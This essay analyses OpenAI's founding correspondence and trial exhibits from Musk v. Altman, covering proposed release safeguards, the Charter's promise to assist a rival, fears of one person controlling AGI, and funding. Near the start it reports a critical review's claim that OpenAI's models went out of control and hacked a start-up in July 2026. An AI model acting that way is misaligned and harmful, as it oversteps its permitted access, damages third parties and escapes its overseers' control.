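Brockman was also optimistic, believing that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He didn't describe a method or define what would count as a solution. The three years ended in early 2021, and the problem is still open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces four outside research groups the company invited to examine whether its models are aligned and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company published in autumn 2026, describes how, that July, OpenAI's models went out of control and hacked a start-up.

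In his next email, five hours later, Musk forwarded a message from Karpathy about money and computing power. He called it "exactly right" and argued that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, but he wrote nothing about safety.

### A second key for dangerous releases

Altman first proposed safeguards in June 2015, a month after asking whether anyone could stop AI. Safety is covered in the first point of his numbered plan, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed to him the safest. He added that, more generally, safety should be a "first-class requirement". He didn't argue for either claim or explain what researchers would have to do to meet the requirement.

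The plan was more specific about who would govern the laboratory. Altman wanted a group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar (the founder of eBay) and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook). They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. He also mentioned a letter on regulation that he and Musk had evidently discussed. Altman would hold it back until the laboratory was running, then publish it as his thoughts on the constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off.

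Musk replied, "Agree on all." The group of five never governed OpenAI. In Brockman's notes of a late 2017 conversation, Musk complains that Gates hadn't even stopped by the office, and that "dustin" had donated but didn't show up in person. The email archive doesn't mention the regulation letter again. OpenAI still asks for rules of some kind in its public policy agenda of June 2026, which lists safety first among its priorities, beginning with the safety, security and accountability of the most advanced models.

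In October 2015, according to The Verge, Altman proposed a separate Safety Board to control releases. He and Musk would be its first two members, and perhaps three more would join over the next year. The board would be the "second key" for "releasing anything that could be dangerous". The phrase presumably refers to missile launches, in which two officers must each turn a key. The laboratory would hold the first key, so it could not release a dangerous system without the board's agreement.

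Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". He could have meant a dangerous direction or one he disliked.

Altman no longer mentioned a Safety Board in his email of November 20. The plan was now for a single board of directors made up of Musk, Altman, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. Under Altman's planned bylaw, dangerous releases would need this board's consent, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

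A rule in the bylaws is firmer than a suggestion in an email, and a researcher who had signed such a contract would have had grounds to object to a reckless release. But much the same people would now develop the technology and decide whether to release it. Sutskever would lead the research and also vote on releasing its results. Altman didn't say who would decide whether a technology was dangerous enough to need a vote. Musk's reply concerned stock, salaries and independence from Y Combinator, and didn't mention the rule.

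It's unclear whether the rule ever took effect. Neither the email archive nor the exhibits that The Verge had listed by May 1, 2026 include the bylaws. The Verge's list does include OpenAI's articles of incorporation, but the passages quoted there contain nothing about consent to releases. They allow the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AI.

Nine years later, in May 2024, OpenAI created something like the second key when it formed a Safety and Security Committee. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had recently left, and Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed the committee's members as Altman and three other directors, and noted that Altman's membership could attract scrutiny given Leike's criticism. At first the committee could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) later reported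 that Altman had left it that September and that OpenAI had given it the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until it was satisfied. The 2015 plan had the same flaw as the original committee, because Altman would have helped to run the laboratory while also holding the key meant to check it.

State officials added outside pressure in 2025, when OpenAI needed their consent to reorganise. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) records that the state negotiated concessions to ensure the company would prioritise safety. The agreement left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business.

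The independence of that control depends on who sits on the two boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not also directors of the company. Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. The reviewers concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but missed their intent. They are hostile to the company, but the overlap is a matter of record, and Altman's November 2015 plan had the same weakness.

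### The safety team and the coin offering

In January 2018 OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which it hoped would raise $10 billion. By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January. On January 21 Altman warned him that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the sale and "possible unintended effects in the future". Altman wanted to consult the whole staff the next day, and Musk replied, "Absolutely."

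Altman doesn't explain the concerns. The safety team may have feared that token holders would gain a claim on AGI that nobody could later withdraw, or they may have worried about fraud and speculation, which were common worries about ICOs that winter. The message is still unusual because it shows safety staff objecting to a fundraising plan and a founder taking their objection to the main funder.

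OpenAI dropped the coin offering, but it's hard to credit the safety team with that. Musk rejected the idea on January 31 because he thought it would make OpenAI lose its credibility. Brockman answered that the founders' thinking had moved in the same direction. The team may have persuaded them, but there are several other possible explanations. By late March, Altman was working on investments with a capped return instead.

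### The promise to stand aside for a rival

Altman sent Musk the draft of the OpenAI Charter on April 2, 2018, and asked for his thoughts. The draft contained the most demanding safeguard in the archive. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years.

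This turns the attitude Brockman had proposed in January into a commitment. The reasoning is that two careful laboratories may both skip precautions if they race each other, but one can work slowly if the other helps it. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" within the hour and didn't ask how it would work.

Under the promise, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, the leading rival, but seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had written that they shared Musk's fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". If they still feared this, DeepMind would not have qualified. The promise also does not cover a race against a careless project, which is the more dangerous kind, so OpenAI would be free to keep racing. And because laboratories often keep their progress secret, OpenAI might not know that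 a competitor was two years from AGI.

OpenAI published the Charter a week later with small changes. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, where the draft had "creative work", and said OpenAI would act "diligently" instead of "assiduously" to minimise conflicts of interest. The promise to stop and assist changed only in its punctuation and a numeral. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

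Altman described the promise differently in March 2019, when he sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. In its short section on safety, after the list of dangers, he wrote that OpenAI was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors ended up with nothing, "as described in our Charter".

The Charter doesn't mention a merger. A company that merges with its rival gets a share in the combined project and probably a say in how to run it, while one that stops and assists may get neither. "Willing" is also weaker than "commit". But the warning to investors is new, and it matters because they might otherwise try to block a deal that left them with nothing.

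The draft has other protections against investors. It required both investors and employees to sign agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came before their own returns. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. A term sheet Altman had sent Musk in August 2018, which The Verge lists among the exhibits, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

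In October 2022, when Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman drafted a reply and showed it to Zilis. He wrote in the draft that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The reply that The Verge quotes from the exhibits doesn't contain those words. In the published letters, Musk never commented on the safety section of the 2019 draft. When he replied in March 2019, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

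OpenAI's Charter still contains the promise to step aside, but Euronews (2026) found no mention of it in the statement of principles the company issued in April 2026. In that statement OpenAI describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" than it was, and says it will be open about when and how its principles change. The company has not announced that it is withdrawing the promise, but it's hard to see who could hold OpenAI to it.

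OpenAI does work with its rivals in another way. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman supported it. All three companies continue to build their own models, so this is much less than the Charter requires. The cooperation has also run into competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals and which the Charter doesn't mention. Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation. If the companies need the government's help to share safety work, they would need much more help for an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

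### What the letters leave out

The archive contains no technical discussion of how to align an AI system. Nobody suggests a way to give a system the right aims, check what aims it has, or keep control of one that is smarter than its makers. The nearest thing to a statement of the problem is the phrase about wrongly specified goals in the 2019 draft, which Altman wrote for the public.

Sutskever's progress reports to Musk come closest to discussing the technical side of safety. In July 2017 he wrote that OpenAI's defence against adversarial examples was starting to work. These are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that cause an AI system to make mistakes a person wouldn't. He expected to "completely solve" the problem by the end of August. In his next report, eight days later, he announced a new adversarial example that could fool a camera from every angle, and didn't mention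 the defence. He also reported that players could beat OpenAI's video-game bot by "playing weirdly", and later that they no longer could. Both problems concern whether a system is reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is part of safety, but he presented them as ordinary engineering.

In the June 2017 report, Sutskever calls self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other, a key path to AGI. He describes the process as "magical" and explains that the only way to succeed at it is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". He doesn't mention any risk, a more surprising omission because eighteen months earlier he had described how a system that improved too fast could end in disaster.

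The archive also contains no estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe was, or of how much OpenAI's work would raise or lower the chance, although the founders did make other forecasts. Musk thought in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant to Google at zero. Sutskever forecast when AI would prove a long-standing theorem. The archive doesn't contain any test that a system would have to pass before release, although both the second key and the planned bylaw would have needed one.

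Some safety work went on outside this correspondence. OpenAI's tax return for 2016, another of the trial exhibits, lists building a safety team among the year's accomplishments, and by January 2018 the team was confident enough to object to the coin offering. Its members must have discussed alignment, but little of that discussion reached Musk in writing. Sutskever's June 2017 report had no heading for safety, though it had headings for computing power, a video game, learning new games, robotics and self-play.

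## Whether fear of one person controlling AGI is safety reasoning

The danger the founders discussed at greatest length was that a person or company would use AGI to rule everyone else. They discussed it mostly while bargaining over their own company, so the same sentences can be read as a warning about AI or as a negotiating move.

### The fear of DeepMind

Musk was the first to raise the fear of one person controlling AGI. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", which he meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. The ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* gives its owner power over others and corrupts whoever keeps it.

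Musk came back to the idea in February 2016, at the end of an email to Brockman about salaries. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if a company with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He didn't explain whether the one mind was an AI system or a person, and the only response he proposed was to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In his statement to *The New York Times* that April, he said more generally that no "one company or person" should control AI's power.

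The published letters contain no argument for why Hassabis in particular would want to rule anybody. The closest thing is a rumour that Zilis passed on to Musk in July 2018. She had heard from Altman and another friend that some of DeepMind's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they didn't trust Hassabis.

### The negotiation with Musk

In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever began to apply the same fear to Musk. Zilis talked with them one weekend about the planned for-profit company, and on August 28 she sent Musk her notes as seven open questions. One was whether he required absolute control at the start, or whether there could be a "creative overrule provision" if everyone else disagreed with him. Another was how long his control would last. On this, Zilis had the impression that they would not bargain over one thing, a firm guarantee that no single person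 would end up with "absolute control of AGI". Power over the company had to be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.

They were not asking Musk to share power immediately. Zilis thought they would accept him having nearly full control if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. A time limit on his control makes sense if one person can safely run a start-up but not an AGI. Sutskever had estimated in July that AGI was at least four years away, so by his forecast Musk's control would have ended before AGI existed.

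Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

Musk was friendlier by September 13, when he sent Sutskever a plan for the board. Sutskever had suggested that Musk appoint three directors and that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman have one seat each, so that neither side could outvote the other. Musk wanted to appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve people, or to sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited was "truly against us, we should probably lose".

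Another rule in the same email would have let Musk decide when to give up control, provided his appointees voted as he wished. Nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant six votes on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees would have had a majority until an eighth director joined, and no eighth director could join without the votes of at least three of them. Musk may not have intended this effect, since he wrote the email after midnight and said he was "super tired".

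### "Honest Thoughts"

On September 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email, also signed by Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The day before, Sutskever and Brockman had been considering their final commitment to the deal. Now they told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They worried that as the company got closer to AGI he would keep his control "despite current intent to the contrary".

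Musk had evidently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Their reply is the part of the email most specific to AI. Engineers at an ordinary company can restrain its owner by threatening to leave, because he needs them. Once a company was on track to AGI, they wrote, it would be "much more important than any individual", and the threat would stop working. If so, the limit on the owner has to be built into the company's structure before then.

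Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when some other structure, which they didn't describe, would avoid the problem.

They also admitted to being "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world", and said that because the idea seemed so hubristic, "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They wrote this almost two years after helping to found a laboratory for building AGI, and ten weeks after Sutskever had sent Musk a timetable for it. They had apparently forecast AGI, budgeted for it and recruited people to build it without thinking much about what would happen afterwards.

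The two gave other reasons for their silence. They had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They had also feared harming the relationship and losing Musk and Altman as partners. They did not cite existing agreement about control as a reason.

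The admission is hard to reconcile with Zilis's notes. In August, Brockman and Sutskever would not accept control by one person. By late September they had been, in their own words, "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug", and had drafted a share table that gave Musk 51.2 percent. They nearly gave up the principle within a month, so they can't have held it very firmly. But they did come back to it, in an email that put their main source of money at risk.

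Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the timestamps in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He called the email the final straw and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the senders made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. He had some reason to suspect this, because they had just told him they had been thinking about their financial return. He didn't respond to their point about dictatorship.

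Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, how it connected to his political goals, and why the CEO title mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing. In his only published reply, sent the next morning, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. A day later, Zilis told Musk that Altman had found the pair's messaging "childish at times" and was taking ten days away to work out how far he could trust them. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, neither Musk nor Altman seems to have taken the criticism well.

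### DeepMind again

With the for-profit talks over, the others went back to worrying about Hassabis. In February 2018, around the time Musk left the board, Zilis texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She wrote that it would be "fundamentally irresponsible to not find a way to slow or alter his path", and that Musk didn't realise how much he could influence Hassabis. Musk doubted he could influence him meaningfully, and they agreed to talk by phone.

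This is an argument on the five-step scale, but Zilis doesn't explain what Hassabis would do with AGI or how Musk might slow him down. In the same conversation, she and Musk were discussing which of OpenAI's people to move to Tesla.

Musk's December 2018 complaint about who held humanity's future was also about Hassabis. The name is blacked out in the email archive but appears as "Demis" in the copy used at the trial. Musk wanted OpenAI to respond by immediately raising billions of dollars a year.

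The founders discussed time limits, overrides and board seats when the possible dictator was Musk, but hiring better people, raising more money or obstructing him when it was Hassabis. Some of this difference was unavoidable because they had no say in how DeepMind was run. Still, they discussed how to keep power over AGI divided only in the 2017 texts.

### Reasons to count it

Permanent rule by one person would be a catastrophe in the sense used here, because everyone else would lose control for good. Tyrants eventually die, and so far they have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Sutskever and Brockman's point about resignations is that AGI could end that dependence.

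Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Altman's testimony that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Musk answered that maybe it "should pass to my children", which Altman called a "particularly hair-raising moment". OpenAI had told much the same story in January, without quoting any note from 2017. Both versions come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit, so the wording may be unreliable. Still, it was a good question for people worried about permanent rule to ask.

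The fear also led to definite proposals, such as a guarantee that power would be spread out after two or three years, which is as specific as any safeguard the founders discussed in private. OpenAI now publicly treats the subject as a matter of safety, writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". In the next paragraph, however, it separately demands that powerful systems be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control".

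### An AGI that obeys its owner

A dictator needs an AGI that follows orders. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman write as if Musk's control over the company guaranteed his control over the AGI, and they never mention that an AGI might be hard to control. Unless someone solves the alignment problem, the chief executive has no more control over the AGI than anyone else does, and it makes little difference whether the board has seven members or sixteen.

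Musk doesn't seem to believe that AGI will obey its owner. At the trial he compared an AI much smarter than people to a very smart child, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. When the child grows up "you can't control that child", he said, but you can instil values such as honesty. If he already thought so in 2017, he was demanding control of something he expected nobody to control. The two positions are compatible if the owner's power is to choose which values the AGI learns. Who owns the company would then matter a great deal, even if the AGI took orders from no one. This is a good argument, but nobody makes it in the published letters from 2017.

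The fear of a dictatorship also depends on a hard takeoff or something close to it. If several companies had equally capable systems, controlling one would make Musk very powerful but not a dictator. Brockman had relied on such a balance in his answers to *Wired*, and if he still believed in it, he had less reason to fear Musk. Nobody raises this point in the published letters from 2017.

If accurate, Musk's account of his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page links the fear of one person controlling AGI to the fear of extinction. Musk gave the account under oath in 2026, recalling conversations from around 2015. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that Page said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives", and called him a "speciesist" for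 caring more about humans. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk telling the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

If Page did say this, then one of the people most likely to control AGI was not troubled by human extinction, and an AGI that obeyed him would not have protected anyone. Wanting to keep AGI away from him would plainly be safety reasoning. However, Musk had told the story many times before, and it helped his case in the lawsuit. Page does not appear in the email archive, where the man Musk fears is Hassabis. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him for good after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google, so the quarrel was partly commercial.

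### Whether the writers applied the fear to themselves

Anyone who wants a share of control over AGI stands to gain by warning about rivals. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt used this against Musk in cross-examination. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt implied that Musk's safety concerns sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel".

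One can test each founder by asking whether he applies the fear to himself. A founder who thinks that sole control of AGI is dangerous in anybody's hands should accept a limit on his own control. The limit must still bind him if he later changes his mind, because the others fear that he will. A founder who fails the test may sincerely believe that he is the one safe exception, but then he fears certain rivals rather than concentrated power.

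Musk said he didn't want to control the final AGI, and he planned for his share of the votes to fall to a quarter, but his rule for adding directors let him decide when that would happen. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. After "Honest Thoughts", Musk offered to continue with the nonprofit, in which he would have owned nothing. By OpenAI's account, he soon asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time.

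Musk then tried to build a counterweight to Google inside Tesla, which he ran. In May 2023, two months after starting xAI, he texted Altman that he was worried about Microsoft having "de facto control over AGI".

Musk may have regarded his own control as a safety measure. In August 2017 Zilis, an ally of Musk, told his money manager, Jared Birchall, that Musk "wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely". Altman was not a neutral witness, but his later explanation fits this. Quartz (2026) reported him saying that Musk was generally unwilling to trust other people with consequential decisions. Musk probably did fear that the wrong person would control AGI, and didn't think he could be that person.

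Altman's record is more mixed. In June 2015 he proposed a governing group of five and wrote that whoever ran the laboratory "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". That would have been a real limit on the chief executive, but Altman proposed it before he had the job. In the draft announcement he sent Musk in March 2019, he is both chief executive and a director.

Altman took no equity, and the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss him. The board did dismiss him in November 2023, but he soon returned, and two of the directors involved, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified that the board's reasons had included "his resistance of board oversight".

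In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman credited Altman with standing his ground against Musk on long-term control. This is weaker evidence of principle because Altman wanted to be chief executive himself. At the trial, KION reported, Altman said he hadn't believed Musk's promise to step back because he had seen at many start-ups that leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. That is also a reason to doubt any similar promise by the head of OpenAI.

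In public Altman states the fear in general terms. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer reported. The ring stood for the ambition of "being the one to control AGI", the same image Musk had applied to DeepMind more than ten years earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) covers an August interview in which Altman, who runs one of the companies most likely to control AI, warned of a future where a handful of companies or people do.

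Sutskever and Brockman do best. According to Zilis's notes, they didn't want only themselves and Altman to have the power to overrule Musk, and suggested a broader board. In "Honest Thoughts" they listed their own failings and said they were willing to give up their equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". This offer is less impressive than it sounds, because if they had given up control to keep Musk, he would have ended up with more of it. Neither was a candidate for sole control either, so they would have lost little under a rule against it.

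Sutskever and Brockman had other motives for resisting Musk. Sutskever testified in 2026 that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", and Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that "the true answer is that we want him out". But if they had only wanted to get rid of Musk, they would have had no reason to question Altman's motives in the same email, since Altman was their strongest ally against Musk.

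The wider count adds four private messages for concentration of power, but only Zilis's notes and "Honest Thoughts" would pass this test. In the other two, from February 2016 and December 2018, Musk presents DeepMind as the danger and wants OpenAI to beat it.

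## How money, recruitment and rivalry figure in the same letters

### Hiring against DeepMind

The founders had to outbid DeepMind for staff before they could beat it. On December 11, 2015, a few hours before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team "to try to kill it". He asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the team members were all "motivated by the mission", but wanted to signal that OpenAI would take care of them.

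Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. About an hour later, Altman reported that Sutskever had given his word and that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind "unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". That afternoon, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side. He said recruitment was their most important consideration.

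The founders knew that the mission was the one thing OpenAI could offer that a richer laboratory couldn't easily match. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had sent Musk a draft of the launch post. He wanted it to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company, and called this "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". Using the mission to recruit doesn't mean it was insincere. It could only attract researchers who cared about it, and some of them gave up a lot of money to join.

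Brockman listed how much in February 2016, when he asked Musk for guidance on the first full-time offers since the launch. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include these figures:

| Who | Yearly pay or offer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | $275,000 salary, plus Y Combinator stock |
| New OpenAI hires | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus in cash or stock |
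| John Schulman, offer from DeepMind | $250,000 in all |
| Ian Goodfellow, at Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch, at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba, spoken offer from Facebook | about $1.25 million |

The day after the launch, OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding team member's $175,000 salary and asked them all to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Tulloch was close to accepting a job but worried about taking a pay cut of about $500,000 a year. Brockman wondered whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept the cut. Musk told Brockman to offer more, because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

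In the published emails about hiring, no one asks what a candidate thinks about the dangers of AI. Brockman considered whether people were committed enough to accept less money, which would have screened out some who didn't care about the mission. But a researcher could find the mission inspiring and still dismiss the danger.

### Microsoft's price

Computing power was the other large expense. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk a draft agreement under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. In return OpenAI would try several Microsoft products and "evangelize" them to other researchers and developers.

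Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time with no contract, so that either side could walk away. Altman said Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotional clause, and that OpenAI's team had wanted a contract to be sure of getting the capacity. Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported that Microsoft would go ahead with no promotional requirement and with either side free to leave at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft didn't use the deal in its advertising. He wrote that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool would be worth "way more than $50M".

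The lack of any mention of safety in this exchange means little, since nobody had reason to think OpenAI's 2016 experiments were dangerous. The exchange does show that Musk would risk losing a large discount to protect OpenAI's independence and reputation.

### What a business building "safe AGI" needs

Sutskever's email of July 12, 2017, is a better test, because it is about AGI and he describes the goal as safe AGI. He first argues that breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are doing if they wait longer. Computer speed therefore limits what they can discover. He expects hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it 10,000 times faster after four. Each overnight experiment would then have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which he thinks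 will take another two to four years to find.

He then lists what OpenAI needs "to be in the business of building safe AGI":

1. The best AI results each year.
2. A cluster of 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, for up to $12 million plus running costs of $5 million to $6 million over the next year.
3. A staff that grows from 55 to 200 by January 2020.
4. An "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras.

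Sutskever could have left out the word "safe" without changing anything on the list. He doesn't say how many of the 200 employees should work on safety, or what anyone should do when AGI arrives.

The list could connect to safety through Sutskever's claim that enough funding would give OpenAI a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". If the first builder determines what AGI is like, then a careful laboratory has to be first, and it needs processors and staff to get there. A large lead could also give it time to take precautions, although Sutskever doesn't make that argument. But the laboratory must also know how to make the system safe, and nothing on the list would produce that knowledge.

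Sutskever's list includes a goal as well as expenses. He says that items two, three and four will require large amounts of capital, but he doesn't say this of the first, which is to have the best results. The omission of safety is therefore hard to explain by supposing that he listed only what he needed Musk to pay for. He may have discussed safety in the blacked-out lines at the end, or thought the existing safety team was already handling it.

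The fourth item is also odd because Sutskever had warned in January 2016 about an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Eighteen months later he wanted an overwhelming amount for OpenAI. The two positions are consistent only if OpenAI could be trusted with the hardware, which he seems to have assumed.

### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk about OpenAI's finances on January 31, 2018. He argued that progress in AI came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and its parent company had earned about $20 billion. OpenAI, he wrote, was "burning cash" and could not keep up.

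He considered turning OpenAI into an ordinary business, but thought that building a product would take too long and distract from research, and that investors might push it "in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more vehicles, and the revenue would pay for AI research on Google's scale. He could see no other way to reach that scale within ten years.

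The forecast was wrong. OpenAI did build a product, and in 2026 it raised $122 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. In the same email, Karpathy wrote that if OpenAI couldn't compete and still published its research, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy the results for free. Sutskever had also argued that openness could make things worse, but he had given a reason, the risk of an unsafe AI in a hard takeoff. Karpathy assumes that helping Google would be bad and doesn't explain why. He may have thought Google would be careless with AGI, or just wanted his own side to win.

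### Money as an aim and money as a means

Most of the record leaves the same uncertainty about whether money was the founders' aim, with safety as a respectable reason for pursuing it, or a means to safe AGI, which they could not build without processors and researchers. Altman defended the second reading at the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Musk argued nearly the reverse, testifying, according to Axios, that to stop AI from "killing us all", people had to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. That would exclude his own company xAI, which he valued at $250 billion when it merged with SpaceX.

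Requests for money are weak evidence of whether a founder wanted to be rich or wanted safe AGI. Both kinds of founder would be about equally likely to ask for 5,000 processors, so dozens of such requests add very little. Counting messages about money has the same limitation, because the project's cost alone could explain how many there are.

We would expect a founder who treats money as a means to turn it down when getting it would make AGI more dangerous, and one who treats it as the aim to take it and find a justification. A founder's private fortune can also help distinguish the two readings, because it doesn't pay for the laboratory's processors. OpenAI had to offer shares to attract staff, but it didn't need its founders to want to be billionaires.

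### Brockman's journal

In the fall of 2017, Brockman wrote about his personal wealth in a journal he had kept since 2010. He described the journal in court as a stream of thoughts that sometimes contradicted one another. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes a now-famous passage that the judge had used in her January order sending the case to trial. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote that September, and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

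Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Brockman was plotting to get rich when he should have been finding money for the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or reject them and let Musk leave to start a competitor, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Calcalist's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial* quotes another line from the entry that supports his account, in which Brockman asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick.

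The context shows that Brockman was weighing who should lead the company, but the question about the billion dollars remains because his own wealth was one of his considerations. That fits his and Sutskever's admission in "Honest Thoughts" that the prospect of a financial return had driven their decisions.

Brockman also worried about power in his journal. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes him wondering whether OpenAI's founders wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". He weighed this against Musk's fame, resources and good sense of what to work on. He was writing for himself, so he had no reason to invent the worry to impress anyone. It's harder to say how much it mattered to him, because getting away from Musk would also have left Brockman with more of the company.

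The entries from November 6, 2017, are mostly about the nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, Musk was then asking Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to it. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a B-corp is a public benefit corporation). The Next Web left out the "if" and reported that he had called his commitment to the nonprofit mission "a lie", but he was giving a reason not to make a promise they might soon break.

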